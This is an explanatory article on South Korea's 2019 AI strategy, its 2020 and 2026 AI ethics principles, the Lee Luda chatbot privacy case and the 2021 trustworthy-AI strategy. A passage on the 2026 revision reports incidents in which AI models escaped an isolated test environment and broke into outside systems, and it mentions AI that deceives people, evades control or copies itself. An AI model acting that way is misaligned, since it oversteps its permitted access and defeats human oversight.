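# South Korea's 2019 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and Its Funding of AI Ethics and Trust

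## What did the 2019 strategy set out to do, and where did ethics fit in?

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (인공지능 국가전략, or the 2019 strategy) is a plan for developing and using AI that South Korea's cabinet adopted on 17 December 2019. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which is responsible for research, telecommunications and the software industry, led the drafting. Most of the plan concerns growth through chips, data, training, start-ups, and the use of AI in factories and public offices. In the last of the plan's nine strategies, the government promised ethical standards for AI and protection against harmful uses. That promise led to the national AI ethics standards of December 2020 and the trustworthy-AI strategy of May 2021, which together form the ethics track of Korean AI policy. The government later issued an AI action plan in December 2025, covered in Asia Economy's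 *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day*, and new non-binding ethics principles in August 2026, covered in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

### From speech to cabinet decision

On 28 October 2019, President Moon Jae-in told DEVIEW, a large conference of Korean AI developers, that the government would propose an AI strategy by the end of the year. His speech is printed at the front of the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He promised that the government would give developers the freedom to experiment, give companies a chance to earn profits, teach AI to people of all ages, and use AI itself at every opportunity. He mentioned ethics in only part of one sentence near the end, saying the government would "pay special attention to changes in the job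 market and AI-related ethical issues".

MSIT had started work in June. By its own account, it consulted about 150 private-sector experts in 13 meetings. The companies it names include Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the telecoms operators SKT and KT, and the internet firms Naver and Kakao. Government research institutes and academics also took part. Some of the meetings dealt with law and education, but the ministry names no consumer, labour or human-rights group. *National Strategy for AI* (2025), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists public consultation among the ways outsiders were involved but gives no details.

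From September, the office of the president's science adviser led talks among three ministries on education, jobs and AI competitiveness. Nineteen other ministries and agencies, from the defence ministry to the patent office, worked with MSIT on the tasks, and MSIT set up an AI Policy Bureau during this process. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported that the draft went to an economic policy meeting on 11 December and to a cabinet meeting chaired by Moon on 17 December.

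### Three areas, nine strategies, 100 tasks

The government sorted its plans into three areas: building an AI "ecosystem", using AI widely, and "people-centered AI". The three areas contain nine strategies, which an annex divides into 100 tasks, each with a responsible ministry. The table shows the number of tasks and the goal that heads each chapter.

| Area | Strategy | Tasks | Goal for 2030 | Starting point |
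| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ecosystem | 1. Infrastructure | 13 | 45,000 kinds of data on open platforms | 1,500 |
| Ecosystem | 2. Technology | 7 | 95% of the US level | 81.6% |
| Ecosystem | 3. Regulation and law | 2 | Top 5 for regulatory environment (IMD) | 26th |
| Ecosystem | 4. Start-ups | 5 | Top 10 for growth of innovative firms (World Economic Forum) | 37th |
| Use | 5. Talent and education | 21 | 10,000 specialists trained a year | 300 |
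| Use | 6. AI across industry | 23 | Up to 455 trillion won of economic effect | none given |
| Use | 7. Digital government | 16 | Top 10 for government responsiveness (World Economic Forum) | 36th |
| People | 8. Job safety net | 9 | Top 5 for life satisfaction (OECD) | 31st |
| People | 9. Preventing dysfunction and establishing AI ethics | 4 | Top 5 for cybersecurity (International Telecommunication Union) | 15th |

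The strategy's three headline goals were to raise Korea from tenth to third in the world for digital competitiveness, to move it from thirtieth into the top ten for quality of life, and to gain as much as 455 trillion won (about 390 billion US dollars at the time) for the economy from AI by 2030. The government took the economic figure from work by the consultancy McKinsey and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government-affiliated policy institute that also had a part in the ethics chapter.

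To supervise the strategy, the government planned to turn the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution into a committee for AI. Ministries would report to strategy meetings under the president, and the government would publish the results. However, the OECD entry lists the strategy as complete, with an end year of 2022, and with a note that it was evaluated but the results are not public.

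### The money, and how much of it was new

The strategy has no overall budget. It does put figures on particular programmes, and four of these are large enough to matter.

The biggest, for AI chips, is 1,009.6 billion won (about 870 million dollars) over 2020–2029, with 488 billion from MSIT and 521.6 billion from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy. Korea already led the world in memory chips, and the government wanted to build on that with "processing-in-memory" designs, which do calculations inside the memory to avoid moving data back and forth to a separate processor. The plan predates the strategy. ETNews reported on a ten-year, trillion-won chip programme in June 2019, after an official presented it at an industry seminar. Large public projects in Korea must first pass a preliminary feasibility study (예비타당성조사), and according to The Elec, a trade publication, the chip programme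 passed with half the budget the two ministries had requested. Kim reported in *Promotion of Next-Generation Intelligent Semiconductor Technology Development Project* (January 2020) that the programme had 89.1 billion won to spend in its first year.

The next sum, 393.9 billion won for 2020–2024, was for an AI cluster in the south-western city of Gwangju, with a data centre, research support for the local car, energy and health industries, and help for start-ups. This project also predated the strategy. Gwangju applied in January 2019 and secured it as a national project, exempt from the feasibility study, according to Park's *Gwangju City to Hold Vision and Strategy Declaration Ceremony*. The government had chosen it under a programme for balanced regional development, as Asia Economy's *AI Data Center, Graduate School, and Other Core Infrastructures Gathered* explains, so it was regional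 policy at least as much as AI policy.

In his speech, Moon used a figure for spending on "data, network and AI". This spending was to rise from 1,158.9 billion won in 2019 to 1,710 billion in the draft budget for 2020, an increase of about 48%. The ministries had written that draft before the strategy appeared, and the category includes 5G networks and data projects as well as AI.

The remaining item, an AI investment fund of about 300 billion won, looks like the only new one of the four. The government planned to raise the money from the Korea IT Fund, an existing investment fund, and from matching contributions by others, and to invest it in start-ups rather than appropriate it for ministries to spend. Lee's *Training 1,000 AI Professionals* summarises MSIT's programme for 2020, in which the fund was still a plan. The four figures cannot simply be added together, because they cover different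 periods and the 1,710 billion won may well include the chip and cluster money for 2020.

Talent and data, the other two priorities, mostly have targets instead of funding amounts. The government would let universities open AI departments more easily, make software and AI courses compulsory in more of the school system, and open all the public data it could by 2021. One data project is relevant to the subject of the ninth strategy. The justice ministry would let companies train algorithms on some 90 million of its facial records, inside a secure facility, to develop an identification and tracking system for airports. The government presented this in the infrastructure chapter as an example of how firms could use personal data that it could not publish.

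### The ethics chapter

The ninth strategy takes up three pages, and the annex divides it into four tasks. "Dysfunction" in its English title means harmful side effects; the law firm Shin & Kim used "adverse effects" in a client briefing.

The first is cyber defence, which MSIT was to carry out alone. The ministry planned a system that would use AI to detect, classify and respond to cyberattacks, along with software to automatically find weak points in devices and networks. A support centre would offer testing and advice to private firms working on AI for information security. These measures apply AI to security and have little to do with whether an AI system treats people fairly or whether its decisions can be explained.

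The second task, assigned to MSIT and all the other ministries, was to prevent misuse. The only example the chapter discusses in detail is deepfakes, synthetic videos that put a real person's face or voice into invented scenes. The government would fund research on detecting them, revise the relevant laws and improve cooperation in criminal investigations, while also supporting medical and camera applications of the same technique. A single line under the same heading mentions a "quality management system" to verify the reliability and safety of AI products and services from 2020. The chapter does not explain who would verify what, or against which standard, and the annex has no separate entry for the system. It is still the part of the ninth strategy closest to the testing and certification work that MSIT took up in 2021.

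The third task deals with ethics itself. MSIT, with the Ministry of Education, was to draw up ethical standards "consistent with global norms" and an action plan in 2020, and to develop ethics courses from 2021. The courses would teach students and ordinary users about bioethics, personal data and how media algorithms work, and teach developers to design "ethical AI architecture". The strategy left the content of the standards for later, but the chapter lists codes that the drafters could study, including those of Google, the engineers' association IEEE, Japan, China and the European Union.

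The Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, was responsible for the fourth task, a long-term system of policy support for protecting users. This system included a policy centre that had opened at KISDI in 2019 and, from 2020, a council of companies, experts and users. KISDI also worked on international rules. Its research director, Sangwon Ko, became a vice-chair of the OECD's working party on AI governance, according to an ITU biography. MSIT later asked KISDI to manage the drafting of the ethics standards.

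None of the four tasks has a budget. The strategy gives amounts for items as small as a 2.2 billion won voucher scheme for 40 would-be founders, so the omission is probably not a matter of style. The chapter's only numerical goal is Korea's rank in the Global Cybersecurity Index, which compares countries' cybersecurity efforts. The chapter aims for the top five by 2030, while the summary page aims for the top three, but Korea could have reached either target without any work on AI ethics. The summary page also lists "global-level AI ethics" as an aim but gives no way to measure it.

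Outsiders could easily miss the ethical part of the strategy. Shin & Kim's *Korean Government Announces National AI Strategy to Bolster the Economy* (2019), published ten days after the cabinet meeting, describes the ninth strategy only in terms of cyberattacks and deepfakes and omits the ethical standards. The firm also warned its clients that civic groups were still opposing the use of big data.

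Research on "explainable AI", meaning systems whose decisions people can follow, matters a good deal for trust, but it is not in the ethics chapter. The government listed it under the second strategy as an example of next-generation technology, alongside AI that learns from small amounts of data. The reason it gave there was commercial, as no country dominated these fields yet and Korea hoped to hold at least five core technologies by 2030.

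### The OECD principles

The "global norms" were mainly those of the OECD, whose members had adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in May 2019. It sets out five principles for trustworthy AI: inclusive growth and sustainable development; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on research investment, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The ethics chapter reproduces both lists.

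Korean officials helped write the OECD principles. Wonki Min, then vice-minister at MSIT, chaired the expert group that drafted them, and the OECD's list of members includes two more Koreans, one from MSIT and one from the National Information Society Agency. Min also chaired the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy. At home he led the work on the 2019 strategy, according to ITIF's *Wonki Min*, a short biography from an American technology think tank. By 2021, 46 countries had signed up to the principles. That year, a Korean speaker recalled the country's role at an event that the OECD (2022) summarised. MSIT's promise to follow global norms therefore meant following principles that its own vice-minister had steered through, and these left each government free to decide how, or whether, to enforce them.

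### "Approve first, regulate later"

The third strategy dealt with regulation and started from a phrase in Moon's speech, "approve first, regulate later". The government wanted to move AI from a positive list, under which a company may do only what the law expressly allows, to a negative list, under which everything is allowed unless the law forbids it. It promised that a roadmap for the change would follow in 2020. It already had a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try out a product that existing law would block, provided that the product does not endanger life or safety. By November 2019 officials had admitted 40 cases to the sandbox for information technology, and 30 of them needed a change in laws or regulations before they could continue outside it.

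In the same chapter, the government also promises a framework law for AI. A one-page outline of the law lists basic principles, support for industry, a duty on the government to respond to changes in employment, a legal basis for "new ethical standards" and for the protection of privacy, and "minimum protection measures (kill switches)", meaning emergency stops, to keep each new technology and service safe and reliable. In a list of open legal questions, the government also asked whether the rules on emergency stops would need criminal penalties. A task force of ministries, companies and academics was to start on the details in 2020.

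These two promises can be partly reconciled. A negative list still prohibits some things, and the government's diagram of the system includes evaluation and management after a product is on the market. A state that lets products in easily also has more reason to want a way of stopping them. The promises are harder to reconcile on timing. If each new service must have an emergency stop, somebody has to decide what counts as one and check that it works. Unless that happens before launch, the first users go without the protection, but a check before launch means regulating first. The outline does not specify whether the government preferred to check before or after launch, or who would do it. MSIT was responsible for both loosening the rules and drafting the safeguards, in consultation with the other ministries.

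The government had thus promised ethical standards both in a code that MSIT could write by itself and in a law that the National Assembly had to pass. The code was ready within a year but had no legal force. South Korea's general AI law did not take effect until January 2026.

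## How were the 2020 ethics standards written, and what do they ask?

MSIT began work on the ethics standards in April 2020, when a working group of experts on AI and ethics started comparing AI ethics principles from Korea and abroad. Korea already had several. In 2018 MSIT and other public bodies issued a charter for the "intelligent information society", and Kakao issued one for its algorithms. The Korea Communications Commission and KISDI published another set of principles in November 2019, which Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020) treats as the forerunner of the 2020 standards.

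### From first draft to adoption

The working group related its findings to theories of moral philosophy and wrote a first draft. The ministry consulted specialists from universities, companies and civic groups for three months, according to its press release on the day of adoption (과기정통부 [MSIT], 2020). The ministry published the draft on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December. The public could also comment by email until 15 December, according to Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*. The government adopted the standards on 23 December, at a plenary meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

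The specialists therefore had three months, and the general public had less than three weeks. The November draft already listed the final text's three principles and ten requirements by name, so any changes from public comments were limited to the clauses under those headings.

In November 2020 the Consumers Union of Korea published a bill of consumer rights for the age of AI. One of its eight principles was relief for people who suffer damage, which none of the standards' ten requirements provides.

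### Three principles and ten requirements

The drafters set one value, "humanity", above the rest, meaning that AI should be useful to people without damaging what is distinctive about them. Three principles follow from this value.

The principle of human dignity is that a human being has a value no machine can replace, so people may develop and use AI only in ways that do not harm life or physical and mental health. The principle of the common good of society is that AI should serve the well-being of as many people as possible and remain accessible to vulnerable groups. The principle of technology fit for its purpose is that AI is a tool for human life and that people must develop and use it by ethical means. This last principle also calls for promoting AI development for human prosperity, which is unusual in a list of ethical limits.

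The ten requirements are meant to put these principles into practice throughout the life of an AI system.

| Requirement | What it asks |
| --- | --- |
| Human rights | Respect the rights and freedoms in democratic values and international human rights law |
| Privacy | Protect privacy at every stage and try to minimise misuse of personal information |
| Respect for diversity | Minimise bias by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion and so on; ensure access and try to spread the benefits |
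| No harm | Do not use AI to hurt people, directly or indirectly; try to prepare for its risks |
| Public character | Use AI for the common interest as well as personal happiness; educate people about its effects |
| Solidarity | Maintain ties between groups, consider future generations and let different parties take part fairly |
| Data management | Use data only for its intended purpose; manage its quality to minimise bias |
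| Accountability | Name who is responsible, and separate the duties of developers, providers and users |
| Safety | Try to prevent dangers, and try to let users control a system that makes an obvious error |
| Transparency | Try to make AI as explainable as the situation calls for; give notice of its use and risks in advance |

The ten requirements consist of 22 clauses, eight of which require only an effort. These include both safety clauses and the explainability clause, which is also the only one of the 22 that mentions conflicts with other principles. Giving prior notice of AI use and not using data for other purposes are worded as plain duties.

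In an appendix, the drafters explained that they did not assume "strong" AI, meaning a system that is sentient, self-aware and able to think and act, and that they did not treat AI as a person. They also wrote that calling AI a means for human ends did not commit them to putting the human species above everything else.

### The standards applied to hiring

Suppose a company buys software to rank job applicants by their CVs and recorded interviews. Under the standards, the company may not reuse the recordings for advertising, because the data management requirement limits the use of data to its intended purpose. The software firm and the employer must make clear who is responsible for what. Someone must also give notice in advance that AI is involved and what could go wrong, but the clause does not specify who should receive the notice. The software firm could therefore notify only the employer,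 its customer, and leave the applicants uninformed.

Bias is harder to address. The requirement to respect diversity means the company must minimise discrimination based on disability, among other things. To check for it, the company needs to know which applicants have a disability, and many of them would rather not say. The requirements on privacy and data management also discourage collecting that information. The standards don't define bias either. An employer could compare the share of each group that the software recommends, or how often it wrongly rejects good candidates from each group, and these two tests can give different results for the same software.

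Applicants and software firms may also disagree about explainability. A rejected applicant would like to know what counted against her, but the firm may reply that publishing its criteria would help competitors and let applicants rehearse the right answers. The standards call for a "suitable" level of explanation, which either side could interpret in its favor. The safety control function is for users, which here most naturally means the recruiter, and the standards give the applicant no way to challenge the result.

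The drafters expected conflicts like these. They chose not to rank the principles and recommended that the people affected, directly or indirectly, seek a compromise through continuing discussion. That advice is reasonable for a national debate about hiring software but of little use to one applicant and one employer, because no one has to hold the discussion and the employer can decide without it.

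### A code meant not to burden business

MSIT called the standards a moral and self-regulatory norm, not a binding law or guideline. According to the preface, they are meant to create conditions for self-regulation without holding back AI research and industrial growth or placing unfair burdens on companies pursuing legitimate profits. The standards apply to everyone from public agencies to ordinary users, but no one faces a penalty for ignoring them.

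The ministry did this partly to spare companies the cost, but it also wanted general principles from which each field could develop its own rules, and a text it could revise as the technology changed. *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the objectives as a foundation for public deliberation and social trust in the technology. Shin & Kim still advised businesses to pay attention, because even a voluntary code showed how the state wanted AI to develop.

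Han reported in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions* that MSIT planned to add practical detail later through checklists for developers, suppliers and users, along with ethics courses. In November 2021, Kim reported in *Is Korea Ready to Transition into the AI Era Like This?* that experts thought the country needed detailed criteria instead of broad declarations, and that its preparation in policy and ethics was well behind its infrastructure.

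The hiring example supports them on detail, but the matter of legal force is less clear. A binding version of the 2020 text would have been nearly unenforceable, because a court could not easily decide whether a company had shown enough solidarity. Starting with a voluntary text was sensible, provided more precise rules followed. The standards set no date for those rules and gave nobody the job of checking whether companies complied.

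### Why the government rewrote the standards

By 2025, part of the problem was that Korea had too many AI ethics guidelines. The trade ministry's standards agency had issued its own checklist (The Korea Times, *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist*, 2024), and the interior ministry had written six principles for public bodies (Financial News, *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector*, 2025). Article 27 of the AI Basic Act also provided for national ethics principles. Digital Today reported concerns that it had become unclear how the guidelines related to one another, which could confuse the people applying them.

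The technology had changed as well. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) lists surveillance at work, lost jobs, copyright, and AI in hiring and evaluation among the new issues. PyTorchKR's *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes official slides that cite incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic. During testing, OpenAI models left an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic models entered outside organisations' systems after a configuration error led them to treat real targets as simulated ones.

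MSIT and KISDI began the revision in December 2025 with a nine-member advisory committee and an eight-member working group. They released a first draft with three values and six principles on 28 May 2026 and took comments until 8 July. They received 116 written opinions (최, 2026, *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*) and added accountability as a separate principle in response. Accountability had been one of the ten requirements in 2020 but had no separate heading in the first draft. After a public forum on 14 August, ministers approved the final text in writing on 21 August, and MSIT announced it three days later.

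### What changed in 2026

The final text, 관계부처 합동's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), appeared in the joint name of the ministries. Its three core values are human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. The last of these replaces technology fit for its purpose, and with it the clause on promoting AI. Seven principles take the place of the ten requirements:

- **Human-centredness:** AI should support people's judgement, allow them to intervene when necessary and not make them overly dependent.
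- **Privacy protection:** nobody should use AI for unjustified surveillance, and people should keep control over their own data.
- **Fairness and inclusiveness:** those involved should try to prevent bias, widen access and let all interested parties take part in discussions about AI.
- **Accountability:** each party should know its duties, victims should obtain effective relief, and more powerful parties should carry more responsibility.
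- **Safety:** precautions should match the level of risk, including risks to mental health, property and public opinion.
- **Reliability:** a system should meet a minimum standard of performance and stay within its purpose and permissions.
- **Transparency:** people should learn that AI is in use and what its limits are, and those involved should try to share its criteria and risks.

The wording is about as firm overall as it was in 2020. Eight of the 20 sentences in the principles are requests to make an effort, almost the same proportion as before, but they are distributed differently among the topics. All three sentences on safety are now plain statements of what people do, while all three on fairness are requests to try.

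An annex assigns tasks under each sentence to providers, users, and government and society. PyTorchKR counts 126 tasks, 36 of them for users. The annex asks users to check AI output before relying on it, not to blame the AI for their own decisions, and not to disable safeguards. It also discusses systems that deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves without anyone intending it. In 2020, the drafters had excluded from their assumptions any AI that could really think and act.

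This text does more for the applicant in the hiring example. The ministries define an "affected person" separately from a user, and the annex says that affected people should be able to know where AI is in use and that providers should set up a procedure for people who are harmed to seek relief. The text still sets no deadline or penalty and names no responsible authority, and the annex says its contents should not be read as new obligations. Like their predecessors, the drafters did not specify which principles take priority when they conflict.

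### The argument over voluntary principles

At the 14 August forum, civic groups and industry asked for different changes to the draft. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야"* (김, 2026) reported that Lee Ji-eun of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted people affected by AI to receive notice, take part in decisions, object and obtain relief. She also asked for independent audits inside companies. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, welcomed a national standard but objected to the draft's inclusion of training data disclosure under transparency, citing copyright and trade secrets. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026) reported that he also worried the wording could influence a law still under debate.

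Each side could find something it wanted in the final standards. The accountability principle includes relief for victims, but no principle gives people a right to object. The two-sentence transparency principle does not mention training data.

MSIT made a more ambitious case for a voluntary text than it had in 2020. Choi Woo-seok, the official in charge of AI safety and trust support, argued that no additional regulation would be needed if people followed the principles properly. His colleague Kim Kyung-man said that even with a law in force, society needed a minimum standard that everyone could accept, and that the process of agreeing on it mattered more than its content.

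Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, described the text as a declaration of values that carries no sanctions, and thought that industries and companies should write the concrete rules for their own services. Choi's argument depends on compliance, and the ministries promised to review the principles regularly but not to measure whether anyone followed them. An unnamed industry official told The Korea Times that the principles had little practical effect and that companies had to do most of what was in them anyway. If so, good conduct by those companies would not show that the voluntary approach had worked. Kim's argument is stronger, because people can learn something from negotiating a shared standard even if it has no legal force.

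Small firms may need help with that. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and software industry association said at the forum that small firms usually have no AI ethics staff and mostly ask whether a rule covers their product. She wanted a detailed manual and an online advice service. MSIT promised a guide with worked cases for the second half of 2026, followed by teaching materials and checklists for different sectors. It had also promised checklists after the 2020 standards, and issued them in 2021 and 2022.

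Without waiting for the guide, the National Research Foundation, which funds academic research, announced seven principles on 7 September 2026 for its own use of AI in managing grants. 박 (2026) reported in *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시* that the foundation started from the three national values and drew on the seven national principles.

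## What did the 2021 trust strategy promise, and what was carried out?

On 23 December 2020, the day the government adopted the ethics standards, a Seoul start-up called Scatter Lab released Lee Luda (이루다), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It had more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The chatbot's replies included racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and some users sent it sexually abusive messages. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021. The trust strategy followed in May, and MSIT and the other ministries used Luda as one of its opening examples.

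### What the regulator found

Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed the feelings in people's messages. It trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 users of these apps had exchanged on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service. The company did not delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses first. The chatbot chose its replies from a separate store of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, so a stranger could receive a sentence that one of them had written in private.

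The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, decided the case on 28 April 2021. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *South Korea* explains that the apps' terms mentioned "new service development", but the commission did not accept this as consent because users could not have guessed from it that their conversations would be used in a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also posted models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. It had collected data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

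The commission found eight violations, all concerning personal data, and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about 93,000 dollars), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. Its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed. The company received no legal penalty for the insults that had caused the public outcry.

MSIT's first response was cautious. Asia Economy's *Seeking Human-Centered AI*, an article on a policy seminar that January, reported the ministry as saying it wanted to keep ethical issues from hindering an industry that was still growing.

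### A definition and ten tasks

The government announced the strategy on 13 May 2021 at a meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. In the text, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (2021), the ministries defined trustworthiness as a standard for dealing with AI's risks and technical limits and preventing harm as its use spreads. They listed five main attributes:

- **Safety:** the system's judgements do not lead it to harm people or the environment.
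- **Explainability:** people can understand the grounds for a result, or reconstruct how it came about when something goes wrong.
- **Transparency:** users can learn how the system works and what it consists of, and can check it.
- **Robustness:** the system performs as intended despite outside interference or extreme conditions.
- **Fairness:** the system does not reach conclusions that discriminate against a group.

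Privacy appears only in a note, as still under discussion, although the only failing a regulator had established in the Luda case concerned privacy. The ministries did plan to include data protection in their guidance for developers.

They divided the work into three strategies and ten tasks.

| Strategy | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Help companies build trustworthy AI | Guidebook, verification and certification; support for small firms; research on core technologies |
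| Make AI safe to use | Reliable training data; rules for high-risk AI; impact assessment; four legal reforms |
| Spread ethical awareness | Ethics education; checklists; a forum and website for public debate |

The strategy aimed partly to make people more willing to use AI. In a survey that the ministries cited, only 55 of 456 people would let AI make an important personal decision for them. Cha's *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* lists three targets for Korea's international rankings by 2025, including fifth place for responsible use of AI. The consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked the country 21st of 34 on that measure in 2020.

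### From guidebook to certificate

The first task had three steps, meant to follow a product from design to launch. A development guidebook would turn general principles into technical requirements. Next, the company or an outside body would use a verification scheme to check whether the product met them. A product that passed could receive a certificate.

The ministries illustrated the first two steps with the OECD's principle of security and safety. This principle leads to the attribute of safety, from which the guidebook derives requirements such as defining the range of results that count as safe and providing a fallback for wrong judgements. The verifier then asks whether the product has more than one source of input data, and whether the developers have decided in advance how it should behave in each accident scenario. The methods include testing the system on random combinations of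 data, to see whether it copes beyond its training examples, and on "corner cases", which are rare situations with dangerous consequences.

The amount of checking depends on the risk. In the ministries' example, a self-driving car must pass five safety checks: duplicate input data, a way to compare the inputs, excluding abnormal data from training, real-time comparison with normal scenarios, and the ability to learn from unforeseen scenarios and avoid the danger. A chatbot only has to exclude abnormal data.

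This makes sense for physical safety, since a chatbot cannot directly injure anyone. But the ministries labelled the chatbot "low-risk" in the same document that used Luda to show why trust mattered. The one remaining check might have kept some abusive messages out of the training data, but it would not have detected that the company lacked consent to use the messages. Fairness and privacy checks would have had to catch most of the problems, and the ministries gave no similar example for those checks.

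The preferred certification scheme was voluntary and led by industry associations. A council of manufacturers, service companies and other interested parties would write the detailed criteria, starting with products such as smart speakers and chatbots. For a speaker, the certifier would look for bias in the training data, examine the transparency and security of the speech-processing algorithms, and check whether the answers were fair. Companies would also be encouraged to publish information about their spending, staff and training on trust.

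To encourage participation, the ministries would consider giving certified products priority in public purchasing, easier contracts with public bodies and help with exports. They would also consider a government certificate for medicine, transport and other fields where AI could endanger life.

### What users would be entitled to

The second strategy contained most of the legal measures. The ministries would first define "high-risk AI", meaning AI that could endanger people, and then require companies to tell users about it before providing a service. Over the medium to long term, they would study three further rights: to refuse the service, to receive an explanation of the AI's decision and to object to that decision. Cha wrote that users "will be able to" do these things, for example when AI screens job applicants, but the ministries promised only to examine the rights in light of foreign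 law, industrial effects, public acceptance and technical feasibility.

Korean law already let people ask for an explanation of an automated credit rating and object to it, according to Asia Economy's *Legislation to Establish AI Explanation Rights and Algorithm Transparency*, which covers the legal roadmap of December 2020. In January 2021, the government had also published a draft amendment to the general privacy law that would let people refuse automated decisions based on personal data, ask for an explanation of them and object to them. The ministries were thus postponing rights in AI policy that the privacy regulator was already trying to legislate.

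The strategy also proposed social impact assessments under Article 56 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Under that article, the state may, but need not, assess how influential digital services affect society, including safety, employment, privacy and the digital divide. The ministries wanted regular assessments that would sort AI services into four grades by how lasting and reversible their harm could be. Services in higher grades would face stronger demands for transparency, explanation and monitoring. Officials would try this on public services such as traffic systems and automated administration before extending it to private ones.

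The four legal reforms came from the same roadmap. They were guidelines for companies to supervise their own algorithms, fairness rules for online platforms' algorithms, criteria for disclosing algorithms without revealing trade secrets, and technical standards for high-risk fields. A law already provided for the technical standards, but the government had held them back because it considered the industry too immature.

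### The case for self-regulation and the case against

The ministries started with voluntary certification because, they said, the market was young, products differed too much for one set of rules, and companies had already begun to regulate themselves. Kakao had its algorithm charter and Naver had issued AI principles in February 2021, while Samsung Electronics and the games company NCSoft were writing their own. The ministries also saw legal uncertainty as an obstacle to the spread of AI. Science minister Choi Ki-young said that clear standards would spare companies confusion and protect the public from harm.

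Later in May 2021, 120 civic groups issued a joint declaration calling for AI policy that guaranteed human rights, safety and democracy. They objected to the government's reliance on ethics and self-regulation. They asked for a binding law that would create public supervision of AI, require companies to disclose information and assess risks, let the people affected take part in decisions, and guarantee relief for those harmed.

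The ministries' own evidence gave the groups some support. Respondents to the survey cited above generally thought government regulation was necessary and did not think it would hold technology back. Scatter Lab was also an awkward example for a policy of helping firms that lacked expertise. The ministries noted that it specialised in AI, that it had raised 5 billion won from SoftBank and that Forbes had named its chief executive a "2030 Power Leader". The problem occurred even though the company had money and technical skill, and punishing it required a binding law.

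However, the ministries' argument about technical standards was a valid reason to delay compulsory certification. In 2021 there was no agreed test for whether a chatbot was fair, and a compulsory certificate based on an immature test could have given false assurance. This was a much weaker reason to avoid telling people that AI is being used to judge them, or letting them object, because neither depends on a reliable test of the software.

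### What followed by 2025

The ministries delivered the guidance first. MSIT, KISDI and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, presented drafts of TTA's development guidebook and KISDI's ethics checklist at a seminar on 23 November 2021 (Jo, *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*). They issued both in 2022, close to the timetable, which had set 2021 for the developers' checklist and 2022 for one aimed at providers and users. TTA later added guidebooks for particular fields, including medicine and self-driving cars.

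The promised ethics forum began in February 2022. Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* reported that at the second meeting, in June, members looked at a checklist for chatbots that Scatter Lab was developing. Scatter Lab, whose product had prompted the strategy, was one of the first companies to adapt the national checklist to its own work.

Certification took longer. The timetable called for research, then a trial, then expansion to other fields by 2025. TTA began issuing voluntary certificates at the end of 2023, after MSIT released a new plan that October, the Plan for Securing AI Ethics and Trustworthiness (인공지능 윤리·신뢰성 확보 추진계획). The OECD's database lists this plan under the English name of the 2021 document, *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). MSIT had new reasons to act, since ChatGPT had made generative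 AI widely available and other governments were agreeing on safety measures, but its method had changed little. The plan was non-binding, and its first aim was to support companies' voluntary commitments.

Under the timetable, school computing courses were also to include new ethics content from 2025. The revised national curriculum, which reached the first year of middle and high school that year, covers AI and its effects on society.

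Progress on impact assessment is harder to match to the promise. An entry in the OECD's policy database describes a 2024 assessment of "safe and trustworthy AI" by MSIT and a state research institute, KISTEP. Experts reviewed AI in healthcare, humanoid robots and brain research, surveyed 125 specialists and 1,000 citizens, and proposed 17 policy tasks. But this was a technology impact assessment, which the 2021 strategy had distinguished from a social impact assessment. It examines the possible future effects of whole branches of technology and does not evaluate particular services already in use.

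One of the four legal reforms stalled in parliament. The timetable relied on a bill on fair dealing by online platforms, but the bill lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

By the end of 2024, companies could get guidance, a checklist and a certificate, all voluntary. Seven companies, including Naver, Kakao and SKT, reported on their own progress at a conference that November, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"*. No law had yet established the promised duty to notify users of high-risk AI.

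### What the AI Basic Act made binding

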